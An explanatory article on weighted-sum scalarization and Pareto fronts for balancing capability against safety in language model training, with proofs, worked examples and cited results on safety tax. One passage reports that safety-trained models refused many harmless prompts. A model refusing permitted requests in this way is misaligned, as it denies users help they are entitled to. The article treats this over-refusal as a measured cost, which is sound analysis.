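# Weighted-sum scalarization for tracing trade-offs between capability and safety in neural network training

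## Two objectives, one model, and the Pareto front

Weighted-sum scalarization lets a developer optimise two or more objectives with tools that can handle only one. The developer multiplies each objective by a weight and optimises the sum. Repeating this with different weights gives a series of models that favour the objectives to different degrees. In neural network training, the two objectives are often capability, meaning how well a model does its tasks, and safety, meaning how reliably it avoids harmful output. If c is the capability score and s is the safety score, with higher being better for both, and w is a weight between 0 and 1, the single objective is w·c + (1 − w)·s. Varying w from 0 to 1 is meant to trace the whole curve of best available compromises, but whether it does depends on the shape of that curve and on which models training finds.

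### A model with two scores

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about the electrical details of igniting a material common in fireworks. OpenAI had trained an earlier model, o3, either to comply or to refuse, and o3 complied with one wording of this question but refused another that asked for the same information. The newer training gives each answer two scores between 0 and 1, one for how well it keeps to the content policy and one for how much it helps the user. A curt refusal is safe but nearly useless, though a refusal that explains itself and points to lawful alternatives can score fairly well on helpfulness. A full set of instructions may be very useful but unsafe. Capability here means helpfulness, whereas in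 other work it means mathematics, coding or general knowledge.

A loss is a number that training lowers, such as a prediction error, and a reward is a number that training raises. Changing the sign turns one into the other. A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible outputs for each input. When no program can check whether an answer is good, the reward usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained on human comparisons. *Equilibrate RLHF* (2025), a paper on balancing helpfulness with safety, gives the usual loss for that network as −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer people preferred, y⁻ the one they rejected, r the reward model's score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores much higher than the rejected one.

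Training then adjusts the policy π to raise the average of r(x, y) − β·KL(π‖π_ref). The second term, the KL penalty, penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, which is often the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own outputs, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the weight of the penalty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the policy may exploit the reward model's errors. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the result as nonsensical text and calls this kind of penalty the most popular safeguard as of 2026.

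### Dominance and the front

Suppose a developer can choose among five models, with invented scores out of 100.

| Model | Capability c | Safety s | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | Pareto optimal |
| B | 70 | 70 | Pareto optimal |
| C | 50 | 85 | Pareto optimal |
| D | 60 | 60 | B is better on both |
| E | 45 | 85 | C is equal on safety, better on capability |

One model dominates another when it scores at least as high on both objectives and higher on at least one. It strictly dominates when it scores higher on both. B strictly dominates D, while C dominates E but not strictly. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so choosing between them requires a judgement about how much safety is worth.

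A model is Pareto optimal when no allowed model dominates it, and weakly Pareto optimal when no allowed model strictly dominates it. E is only weakly Pareto optimal, because no model on the list beats its safety score of 85, but C matches that score with five more points of capability. The weak version needs a name because at w = 0 the weighted sum ignores capability and rates C and E as equals. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), states these definitions for losses, so its inequalities are reversed.

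The attainable set consists of all pairs (c, s) that some allowed model achieves. In the table, it has five points. The Pareto front consists of the pairs achieved by the Pareto-optimal models, which here are (80, 40), (70, 70) and (50, 85). When a network's parameters vary continuously, the attainable set is normally a curve or a region with infinitely many points, and the front lies along its upper right edge.

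A trade-off exists only at the front. Someone using D can switch to B and gain ten points on each objective. Someone using B can't improve one objective without giving up some of the other, and switching to C would add fifteen points of safety but lose twenty points of capability. E is the borderline case because it can be improved on capability with no change in safety.

The Pareto front depends on which models are allowed. A sixth model at (75, 90) would dominate B, C, D and E, leaving A as the only other point on the front. New data, a larger network or a better training method adds models to the list. Adding models can move the front outward or leave it unchanged, but cannot move it inward. A claim that a model lies on the front is therefore relative to a set of alternatives, which authors often don't state.

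### The set of parameters and the set of scores

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model has billions of them. The allowed settings of these numbers form the feasible set. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* calls the space of candidate solutions the decision space and the space of their scores the objective space. A network with a billion parameters is a point in a billion-dimensional decision space, and its pair of scores (c, s) is a point in a plane. *Weak Pareto Boundary* (2025) calls what is here the attainable set the "feasible objective region", a term that is easy to confuse with the feasible set.

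The mistake matters because the main theorem about weighted sums requires the attainable set of scores to be convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points, and a convex set of parameters does not guarantee this. Suppose a toy model has one parameter θ between 0 and 1, with scores c = θ² and s = (1 − θ)². Its feasible set is an interval, which is convex. Setting θ = 1 gives the scores (1, 0), and θ = 0 gives (0, 1). The midpoint between these two pairs is (½, ½), but θ = ½ gives only (¼, ¼). No other θ reaches the midpoint either, because √c + √s = 1 for every θ, and the sum at (½, ½) is about 1.41. The attainable set is therefore not convex. Every point in it is also Pareto optimal, because raising θ always raises c and lowers s.

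A real network's parameters can usually take any real value, so its feasible set is trivially convex, but this tells us nothing about the scores. The geometry changes if the developer chooses among policies instead of parameters, because averaging two policies' output probabilities does average their expected rewards.

### What training raises and what a benchmark reports

The two scores also need precise definitions, because the measure used in training differs from the one people use to judge the finished model. Training requires a number that a computer can evaluate at every step, preferably one with a gradient (the direction in parameter space that changes the number fastest). *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate notation for the two measures. It defines capability through an evaluation metric, notes that such metrics are often non-differentiable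 or resource-intensive, and trains with a differentiable loss as a proxy. The gap is wider for human preferences. According to *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the true reward cannot be accessed at all, and the reward model is only a proxy for it.

At OpenAI, Yuan and colleagues train with a reward that multiplies the helpfulness score by the safety score instead of taking a weighted sum, so a clearly unsafe answer gets zero reward however helpful it is. For the evaluation, they sampled four answers to each of roughly 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. A reasoning model graded safety as 0 or 1 and helpfulness from 1 to 4, and they averaged helpfulness only over the answers graded safe. Two models with different safety rates therefore have their helpfulness averaged over different sets of answers, and neither the safety rate nor the helpfulness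 average is the quantity that training raised.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. On harmful prompts, the training reward adds four grades from GPT-4o: whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether the output is free of malicious content, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The paper reports performance on publicly available safety benchmarks.

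Here "objective" always means a quantity that training optimizes. A weight sweep acts on the objectives, and any mathematical guarantee about the sweep applies to them. Benchmark scores have their own attainable set and Pareto front. A model may be Pareto optimal on two reward-model scores while another model dominates it on the two benchmarks a buyer cares about.

### What a safety tax measures

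In its broad sense, the alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers sacrifice to build an aligned AI system instead of an unaligned one. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry lists extra developer time, extra computing power and lost performance. The essay *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* treats lost performance separately. If the unaligned model has performance Z on some capability and the aligned model has Z′ < Z, there is a performance tax on that capability. Alignment training sometimes raises benchmark scores, which makes the tax negative. Only the performance tax shows up in a plot of c against s, so from here on "safety tax" means a measured loss of capability after safety training.

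*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of alignment taxes to Askell and colleagues in 2021. For reasoning models, Sun, Liu and colleagues express this tax as max(0, c(θ₀) − c(θ)) in this report's notation, where θ₀ is the parameters before safety training and θ is the parameters after it.

A safety-trained model can have a positive tax and still be far below the front, because the formula compares it only with the model before safety training, while Pareto optimality compares it with every allowed alternative. The same researchers found this in a reasoning model with seven billion parameters. They measured capability as the average of five benchmarks in mathematics, coding and knowledge, and safety as the average of eight safety measures.

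| Model | Capability | Safety | Safety tax | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 65.50 | 44.03 | | 4.67% |
| After STAR-1 | 61.46 | 82.77 | 4.04 | 35.00% |
| After SAVeR² | 64.82 | 92.80 | 0.68 | 47.67% |

STAR-1, an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on safety-minded examples of reasoning, gains 39 points of safety and loses four points of capability. SAVeR² scores higher than STAR-1 on both, so the first two rows alone overstate how much capability must be lost for that gain in safety. SAVeR² trains on safety and reasoning problems together, and whenever the safety update would lower the reasoning reward, it removes the conflicting part of the update. Its remaining tax of 0.68 is hardly measurable, because one of the five capability benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only thirty questions, and a single answer on it moves the average by 0.67. On the fourteen-billion-parameter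 model, SAVeR² scored 73.84, slightly above the untrained baseline's 73.35, so the formula gives no tax, while STAR-1 fell to 68.70.

If refusals of harmless prompts (last column) count as a third objective, SAVeR² no longer dominates STAR-1, because it refuses more of them. A method can therefore improve on two plotted objectives partly by getting worse on one that isn't plotted. A variant of SAVeR² that also trains on harmless prompts lowers the rate to 22.33%, which is below STAR-1's but still nearly five times the original model's.

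Averaging benchmark scores can also hide trade-offs on individual tests. Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model safety training by direct preference optimization, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In averages of their published scores, capability fell from 56.9 to 55.3 and safety rose from 55.8 to 72.6. When they removed the part of each safety update that lay along directions important for general capability, the averages were 56.5 for capability and 78.9 for safety, both higher than with the unmodified method. But the unmodified method still scored slightly higher on two of the six capability tests, so the modified method dominates it on the averages but not when each test is treated as a separate objective.

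Such comparisons are limited as evidence against STAR-1 because SAVeR² differs from it in data as well as method, and a developer restricted to STAR-1's recipe might already be at the front of what that recipe allows. A controlled experiment by Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI partly addresses this objection. They trained two models with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other post-training data, changing only the style of safety training. The model trained on safe completions was safer on ambiguous requests, about as safe on the rest, and more helpful than the one trained to refuse. The refusal-trained model had therefore given up more helpfulness than its level of safety required.

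*Safety Tax* (2025), which applied the name to reasoning models, concludes that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, but limits this claim to one pipeline that trains for reasoning first and for safety afterwards. Training on plain refusals restored more safety than training on a dataset of safe reasoning, but reduced reasoning accuracy more. Neither result dominates the other, but this doesn't show that either is on the Pareto front, because two points below the front can also fail to dominate each other.

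Training a model shows that its pair of scores is attainable, so no point of the front can lie below and to the left of that pair. But training more models, however many, can't prove that nothing lies beyond the pairs already found. Proving that requires an argument that covers every allowed model, which an exact maximiser of a weighted sum provides.

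## How a weighted sum selects one point

For a fixed weight w, the method searches all allowed parameter settings θ for the one with the highest value of

w·c(θ) + (1 − w)·s(θ).

The weight stays constant during training, so any optimiser that can raise a single objective can raise this sum. Papers on neural networks often minimise losses instead. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the common objective for protecting a language model's safety during fine-tuning as α × safety loss + (1 − α) × utility loss, where utility means performance on the new task. Its α corresponds to 1 − w.

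A developer can also set the weight by mixing data, without computing a weighted sum. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on two language pairs and drew examples from each pair in proportion to its weight, which makes the expected training loss equal to the weighted sum. Likewise, if 30% of the examples in a fine-tuning run are safety examples, the average safety loss has a weight of 0.3.

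### The last line to touch the attainable set

With capability c on the horizontal axis and safety s on the vertical axis, all pairs with the same weighted sum k lie on the straight line w·c + (1 − w)·s = k. When w is strictly between 0 and 1, this line slopes downward, and increasing k moves it up and to the right without changing its slope. The maximisers are the last points of the attainable set that the line touches as k increases. Raimundo, Ferreira and Von Zuben (2023) draw the same picture in *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives*, but they minimise the objectives, so their line slides towards the origin.

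Once the line has reached its final position, no attainable pair lies beyond it. If the highest possible weighted sum at w = 0.5 is 0.65, for example, no allowed model has c + s above 1.3, so none can score (0.8, 0.6), even if nobody has tried to train one that does.

The tilt of the line sets an exchange rate between the objectives. Two models on the same line tie, so if one has Δc more capability than the other, their difference in safety Δs must satisfy w·Δc + (1 − w)·Δs = 0. This gives

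Δs = −[w/(1 − w)]·Δc,

which means that one unit of capability is worth w/(1 − w) units of safety. At w = 0.5 the rate is one for one. At w = 0.8 a unit of capability is worth four units of safety, and at w = 0.2 it is worth a quarter of a unit. Equal steps in w are not equal steps in the rate: going from 0.5 to 0.6 raises it from 1 to 1.5, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it from 9 to 99. A developer who already knows the acceptable rate r can set w = r/(1 + r).

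A weighted sum trades capability for safety at the same rate everywhere on the plot, so it can't represent the view that the first few points of safety matter more than the last few. In *Decision Methods and Models*, Cordone (2024) contrasts this sum with nonlinear utility functions, whose lines of equal value are curved.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives an example of how changing the weights can change a model's answer. Its training method takes a weight for each objective. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for sexually explicit content. When trained with equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, it still declined to write the explicit content but offered a romantic scene built on character and atmosphere. A single prompt only illustrates the effect, but the answer changed in the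 expected direction, since the second weighting quadruples the weight of helpfulness relative to harmlessness.

### Why positive weights give a Pareto-optimal model

Suppose θ* maximises the weighted sum over all allowed models and both weights are positive. Suppose also, for contradiction, that another allowed model θ′ dominates it. Then c(θ′) ≥ c(θ*) and s(θ′) ≥ s(θ*), and at least one of these inequalities is strict. Multiplying each by its positive weight and adding them gives

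w·c(θ′) + (1 − w)·s(θ′) > w·c(θ*) + (1 − w)·s(θ*).

So θ′ has a higher weighted sum than θ*, which contradicts the assumption that θ* is a maximiser. No allowed model dominates θ*, so θ* is Pareto optimal. Xin and colleagues give this proof for any number of losses.

The proof doesn't use convexity or smoothness, so it applies to neural networks as well as short lists of models. Hugh Everett made a similar point about Lagrange multipliers in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (1963). Dividing the weighted sum by w turns it into c + λ·s, where the multiplier λ is (1 − w)/w. Everett called the method "fail-safe" because it may not solve every problem, but any solution it finds is correct. Here, that means no allowed model is both more capable than the maximiser and at least as safe. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal point maximises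 the sum for some weight, needs an extra condition such as convexity.

The theorem can also show that Pareto-optimal solutions exist. *Gradient Based Biobjective Shape Optimization to Improve Reliability and Cost* (Doganay, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2019) studies ceramic components that should be unlikely to break and small in volume. It proves that the weighted sum has a minimiser at every weight strictly between 0 and 1. Each minimiser is Pareto optimal, so at least one Pareto-optimal shape exists.

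If one weight is zero, the proof fails because an advantage on that objective adds nothing to the sum. In the earlier five-model example, models C (50, 85) and E (45, 85) therefore tie at w = 0, and an optimiser may return E even though C dominates it. At w = 0.01 the tie breaks, with sums of 84.65 for C and 84.60 for E. A zero weight still guarantees weak Pareto optimality, since a model that was strictly better on both objectives would have a higher sum at any weight. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams and Cai, 2024) allows zero weights and so describes the method as finding weakly efficient (weakly Pareto-optimal) solutions.

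Such ties are likely when the safety score has a ceiling. A model that refuses every request can have a perfect safety score, and so can a useful model that never gives an unsafe answer. Training for safety alone does not favor the useful one. However, if only one model reaches the highest safety score, the model selected at w = 0 is Pareto optimal, because any model that dominated it would have to match that score.

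### An example with three models

Suppose the allowed models are the three below, with scores between 0 and 1.

| Model | Capability c | Safety s | Weighted sum | Highest when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.7w | w is above about 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.1w | w is between 0.375 and about 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.7w | w is below 0.375 |

Models 2 and 3 tie when 0.6 + 0.1w = 0.9 − 0.7w, which gives w = 0.375. Models 1 and 2 tie when 0.2 + 0.7w = 0.6 + 0.1w, which gives w = 2/3. Both weights follow from the exchange rate. Switching from model 2 to model 3 gains 0.3 of safety and loses 0.5 of capability, so it raises the weighted sum only if a unit of capability is worth less than 0.6 units of safety. Switching from model 2 to model 1 gains 0.2 of capability and loses 0.4 of safety, so it raises the sum only if a unit of capability is worth more than 2 units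 of safety. Model 2 is the best choice at every rate between 0.6 and 2.

An interval of weights can therefore select the same model. A sweep from w = 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 takes nine runs and finds each of the three models three times. Near a tie, however, a tiny change in weight has a large effect. Moving w from 0.37 to 0.38 raises capability from 0.2 to 0.7 and lowers safety from 0.9 to 0.6.

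Cordone calls the set of weights at which a solution is optimal the solution's support. In problems with finitely many solutions, the support is often a range of weights, as it is here, while in continuous problems it is often a single weight. Some Pareto-optimal solutions have an empty support, so no weight selects them.

### Raising the weight never lowers capability

In the example, the selected model's capability only rises as w increases, and its safety only falls. The same is true for any attainable set, except that a score may also stay the same. Take two weights a < b. Let (c_a, s_a) be the scores of a maximiser at w = a, and (c_b, s_b) those of a maximiser at w = b. Each has at least as high a sum as the other at its own weight:

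a·c_a + (1 − a)·s_a ≥ a·c_b + (1 − a)·s_b

b·c_b + (1 − b)·s_b ≥ b·c_a + (1 − b)·s_a

Multiply the upper inequality by 1 − b and the lower one by 1 − a, then add them. The safety terms cancel, leaving

(b − a)·(c_b − c_a) ≥ 0.

Since b − a is positive, c_b is at least c_a. For safety, multiplying the upper inequality by b and the lower one by a before adding them cancels the capability terms and leaves (b − a)·(s_a − s_b) ≥ 0, so s_b is at most s_a. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017), an earlier version of the paper by Raimundo and colleagues, proves the same result for minimised objectives by ruling out the alternatives one at a time.

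With three or more objectives, the guarantee is weaker. If one weight rises and the others shrink in proportion, the other objectives act as a single combined objective. The objective with the raised weight can't fall and the combined objective can't rise, but each objective within the combination may rise or fall.

### When a sweep runs the wrong way

A developer may increase w between two training runs and find that capability falls or safety rises. If both runs could reach the same set of models, then at least one run did not fully maximise the weighted sum, noise distorted the scores, or the plotted scores differ from the quantities in the sum.

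Small shortfalls in training can cause large reversals when the weights are close together. If each run ends within ε of the highest possible weighted sum, the derivation above gives

c_b − c_a ≥ −ε·(2 − a − b)/(b − a).

With ε = 0.01, capability can fall by up to 0.09 when w rises from 0.5 to 0.6, but by less than 0.02 when w rises from 0.2 to 0.8. A fall between neighbouring weights is therefore weak evidence of a serious failure, much weaker than a fall between distant weights.

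*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) varied the weight on helpfulness in a reward made up of separately weighted criteria, while keeping the prompts, candidate answers and training procedure fixed. As predicted, raising that weight made the trained models more helpful and also more harmful.

*Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite kind of result. The researchers trained language models to write process models, which are formal descriptions of how a business process runs, and weighted the reward towards different aspects of quality. For an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, extra weight did not improve the aspect it favoured. For a fourteen-billion-parameter Qwen model, extra weight on any aspect improved pragmatic quality and worsened syntactic quality. The paper suggests that the Llama model started near a single mode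 of behaviour and that the weighted rewards pushed it away without a path to a better one. If so, the cause was incomplete optimisation, and a better policy may have existed that training did not reach.

Limits on training time can have the same effect. Doganay and colleagues stop each run after a set number of steps if it hasn't converged, and warn that the result may not even be close to a point that satisfies the basic conditions for local optimality.

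Repeating a run with new random seeds helps detect noise but can miss poor tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated searches that tried only three learning rates (the learning rate controls the size of each training step) and kept the best result. The standard deviation of the results was six to seven times as large when they changed which three rates they tried as when they changed the seed. A reversal can therefore persist across seeds only because the learning rate suits one weight better than another.

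Xin and colleagues also found a clear trade-off in training losses that did not appear on test data, in a model that translates English into Romanian and French. They had about 0.6 million Romanian training examples and 41 million French ones. On test data, one mixture, close to 0.3 and 0.7, was best for both languages. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to the training losses. They attribute the test results mainly to how strongly training regularised the Romanian task, meaning how well it kept the model from fitting the small dataset too closely.

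A reversal may also come from a notation error. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on four kinds of task with different values of α. They report that raising α consistently improved task performance and made the model comply with more malicious requests. But in their printed formula α multiplies the safety loss, so raising it should have had the opposite effect. Noise is unlikely to explain a consistent pattern across four kinds of task, so α probably multiplied a different loss in the experiment than in the formula.

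As w increases, capability can rise and safety can fall smoothly, as expected, even if every model in the sweep lies below the Pareto front. This can happen when every run stops equally early, so that better models exist at every weight.

### A weight depends on the units

Suppose someone reports the safety scores in the three-model example on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1. The models' scores are now (0.9, 2), (0.7, 6) and (0.2, 9). At w = 0.5 the sums are 1.45, 3.35 and 4.6, so model 3 wins instead of model 2. Model 2 now wins only when w is between about 0.857 and 0.952. The nine-run sweep from 0.1 to 0.9 returns model 3 eight times, model 2 once and model 1 never.

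If the safety score is multiplied by 10, each new unit of safety equals a tenth of an old one. To keep the same choice, the developer has to multiply the exchange rate w/(1 − w) by 10, so an old weight of 0.5 becomes 10/11, or about 0.909. The front still contains the same models, and only the weights that select them change. Adding a constant to a score doesn't change which model a weight selects, because it changes every model's weighted sum by the same amount.

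Xin and colleagues ran into this problem with CityScapes, a set of street images on which a network learns to label the parts of a scene and estimate their depth. The labelling loss was about ten times the depth loss, and most of the best trade-offs on test data came from labelling weights below 0.2. If the ratio is exactly ten, the two terms contribute equally at a labelling weight of 1/11, or about 0.09. For the same reason, Doganay and colleagues rescaled their two objectives before applying the weights.

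The units of a reward model are harder to interpret. Under the usual training loss, a one-unit difference between two answers' scores means predicted odds of about 2.7 to 1 that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. For a safety reward model, the unit reflects how predictably people judge one answer safer than another, not how much harm the less safe answer would do. Equal weights on a helpfulness reward and a safety reward therefore don't mean that the developer values helpfulness and safety equally.

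## When varying the weight reaches every point

Every model that maximises a weighted sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal. A weight sweep can trace the whole front only if every Pareto-optimal model also maximises the sum for some weight. Xin and colleagues call this a partial converse because it requires an extra assumption, in their case that the losses are convex. They add that, under this assumption, no algorithm can outperform training to convergence on a weighted sum with well-chosen weights, because every Pareto-optimal model that another algorithm might find also maximises the sum for some weight.

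The general condition concerns an enlarged version of the attainable set, which also includes every pair of scores that is no better than some attainable pair on either objective. If (0.7, 0.6) is attainable, the enlarged set also contains (0.7, 0.5), (0.2, 0.6) and (−3, −8), whether or not any model has those scores. The added pairs don't change the front, because an attainable pair dominates each of them, and they don't change the highest weighted sum, because lowering a score can't raise the sum when the weights are non-negative. But they fill in the area below and to the left of the front, so the shape of the region of poor models no longer matters. For example, an arc of a circle from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that bulges outward is not a convex set, because the straight segment between its ends runs below it, but its enlarged set is convex.

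The theorem is as follows. If the enlarged set is convex and (c\*, s\*) are the scores of a Pareto-optimal model, then there is a weight w from 0 to 1 such that

w·c + (1 − w)·s ≤ w·c\* + (1 − w)·s\*

for every attainable pair (c, s). Optimisation researchers call a Pareto-optimal point with such a weight supported.

If the enlarged set is convex, each further unit of capability along the front requires giving up at least as much safety as the one before. Convexity is sufficient for varying the weight to reach every point on the front, but it is not necessary. The enlarged set of the three-model list in the previous section is not convex, because a finite list gives it a staircase-shaped edge, yet each of the three models has the best weighted sum at some weights.

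### The proof by a separating line

Let P = (c\*, s\*) be the Pareto-optimal pair, and let Q be the set of all pairs with c > c\* and s > s\*. On the plot, Q is the quarter-plane above and to the right of P, without its edges. No pair in Q belongs to the enlarged set. If one did, some attainable pair would be at least as good as it on both objectives, and therefore better than P on both, so P would not be Pareto-optimal.

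Q is convex, and the enlarged set is convex by assumption. The separating hyperplane theorem, a standard result in geometry, guarantees a straight line between any two non-empty convex sets in the plane that have no point in common. So there are numbers a, b and k, with a and b not both zero, such that

a·c + b·s ≤ k for every pair in the enlarged set,

a·c + b·s ≥ k for every pair in Q.

No other step of the proof uses convexity.

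Neither a nor b can be negative. The enlarged set contains (c\* − t, s\*) for every positive t. If a were negative, a·(c\* − t) would grow without limit as t increased, and a·c + b·s would eventually exceed k. The same argument applies to b, using the points (c\*, s\* − t).

The line also passes through P. Since P is in the enlarged set, a·c\* + b·s\* ≤ k. For every positive ε, the pair (c\* + ε, s\* + ε) is in Q, so its weighted sum is at least k. Letting ε shrink to zero gives a·c\* + b·s\* ≥ k, so the weighted sum at P is exactly k.

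Every attainable pair therefore satisfies a·c + b·s ≤ a·c\* + b·s\*. Dividing by the positive number a + b and setting w = a/(a + b) gives the theorem. With more than two objectives, a plane or hyperplane replaces the line. The proof uses only the fact that no attainable pair beats P on both objectives, so it also covers weakly Pareto-optimal models. It does not rule out w = 0 or w = 1.

*Multicriteria Optimisation, a Primer* (Grasmair, 2024) uses gradients to prove the theorem for convex, differentiable losses and unrestricted parameters. At a Pareto-optimal setting, no step in any direction, however small, lowers every loss. Gordan's theorem, a result about linear inequalities, then guarantees non-negative weights for which the weighted gradients sum to zero, so the weighted loss is flat at that setting. Because the weighted loss is convex, this flat point is a global minimum, whereas without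 convexity it may be only a local minimum or even a maximum.

### Why a convex feasible set is not enough

The theorem requires convexity in the space of scores, but a developer usually starts from the parameters and the objectives as functions of them. In those terms, it is enough that the feasible set is convex and both objectives are concave. An objective f is concave if

f(t·θ₁ + (1 − t)·θ₂) ≥ t·f(θ₁) + (1 − t)·f(θ₂)

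for any two settings θ₁ and θ₂ and any t between 0 and 1. A convex feasible set ensures that the blend t·θ₁ + (1 − t)·θ₂ is an allowed model. Concavity ensures that the blend scores at least as high on each objective as the average of the two original models, with the same t. The average pair is therefore in the enlarged set, and so is the average of any two pairs below the original ones. For losses, the inequality is reversed and the functions must be convex.

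If the objectives aren't concave, the blend may score below the average, as in the earlier toy model with scores θ² and (1 − θ)². The same two functions, written as x² and (1 − x)² with x between 0 and 1, illustrate how this affects a sweep over the weight. We first treat them as losses, with weight w on x² and 1 − w on (1 − x)². The derivative of the weighted loss is 2wx − 2(1 − w)(1 − x), which is zero at x = 1 − w. The second derivative is 2, so this is the minimum, and the losses there are (1 − w)² and w². As w goes from 0 to 1, the minimum passes through every value of x from 1 to 0.

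If the same functions are instead scores to maximise, their weighted sum is w at x = 1 and 1 − w at x = 0. For x strictly between 0 and 1, x² is less than x and (1 − x)² is less than 1 − x, so the sum is less than w·x + (1 − w)·(1 − x). That expression is a weighted average of w and 1 − w, so it can't exceed the larger of them, and the maximum is always at x = 0 or x = 1.

| w | x when minimising | Losses | x when maximising | Scores |
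|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | (0.81, 0.01) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | (0.49, 0.09) | 0 | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.25, 0.25) | 0 or 1 | (0, 1) or (1, 0) |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | (0.09, 0.49) | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | (0.01, 0.81) | 1 | (1, 0) |

The point x = 1 − w, where the derivative is zero, is the best choice for minimising and the worst for maximising. The feasible set and the curve of attainable pairs are the same in both cases. The curve bulges towards the lower left, where the better pairs lie for losses, and away from the upper right, where the better pairs lie for scores. Every x is Pareto optimal in both cases, but sweeping the weight while maximising scores finds only two points of the front.

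A single nonconvex loss can be enough to make positive weights miss Pareto optimal points. In an example by Grasmair, x and y each range from 0 to 1, and the losses are x + y and 2 − x² − y². The feasible square is convex, and so is x + y because it is linear, but 2 − x² − y² is concave. Every point on the square's four edges is Pareto optimal, yet positive weights select only corners. They select (0, 0) when x + y has the larger weight, (1, 1) when it has the smaller weight, and any of the four corners when the weights are equal.

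A sweep can also succeed when the objectives are not all concave. If c = x² and s = 1 − x⁴, with x again between 0 and 1, then c is not concave in x. But s = 1 − c², so the front bulges outward and a sweep from w = 0 to w = 1 reaches all of it. So showing that an objective is not concave in a network's parameters doesn't show that a sweep will miss part of the front.

The scale of the scores also affects which points a sweep can reach. Taking the fourth root of the scores x² and (1 − x)² gives √x and √(1 − x). This doesn't change the ranking of the models on each objective or the set of Pareto-optimal models. But the new scores satisfy c² + s² = 1, which is an arc that bulges outward, so a sweep can now reach every point. *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization* (Neussel and Stein, 2026) studies how transformations that preserve the Pareto-optimal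 models affect which points a weighted sum can reach.

### The ends of a quarter disc

Suppose the attainable set is the quarter disc c² + s² ≤ 1, with c and s non-negative. It is convex, and its front is the arc from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The last line to touch the disc at weight w meets the arc at

c = w/D and s = (1 − w)/D, where D = √(w² + (1 − w)²).

At w = 0.5 the selected point is (0.707, 0.707), at w = 0.9 it is about (0.994, 0.110), and at w = 0.99 it is about (0.99995, 0.0101). The selected safety score is positive for every w below 1, so only w = 1 selects (1, 0), even though (1, 0) is Pareto optimal.

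Near that end, safety can rise with little loss of capability. Moving along the arc from (1, 0) to a safety score of ε lowers capability by 1 − √(1 − ε²), or about ε²/2, so the safety gained per unit of capability lost is about 2/ε. A safety score of 0.1 lowers capability by about 0.005, a ratio of 20 to 1, and a score of 0.01 lowers it by about 0.00005, a ratio of 200 to 1. At w = 0.99, a unit of capability counts as much as 99 units of safety, so the move to 0.01 raises the weighted sum. For any larger w below 1, a small enough move still raises the sum, because 2/ε has no upper limit as ε shrinks. Only w = 1 therefore selects (1, 0), and by symmetry only w = 0 selects (0, 1).

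This is why the theorem guarantees non-negative weights instead of positive ones. Könen and Stiglmayr (2025), in *On Supportedness in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization*, note that definitions of "supported" differ on this point, sometimes within a single publication. They use "supported" only for points that are optimal for some choice of positive weights, and "weakly supported" when zero weights are also allowed. The definition used here allows w = 0 and w = 1, so both ends of the arc are supported.

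### Proper efficiency

Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, a RAND memorandum published as a journal article in 1968, treats points such as (1, 0) as anomalies and defines proper efficiency to exclude them. "Efficient" is another word for Pareto optimal. With two objectives, a Pareto-optimal model is properly efficient if there is a fixed number M such that no allowed alternative gains more than M units of one objective per unit lost on the other. This limit must hold both when safety is gained and capability lost, and when capability is gained and safety lost. No value of M works for the point (1, 0). With more objectives, an alternative may lose on several at once, and the gain must then be at most M times the loss on at least one of them.

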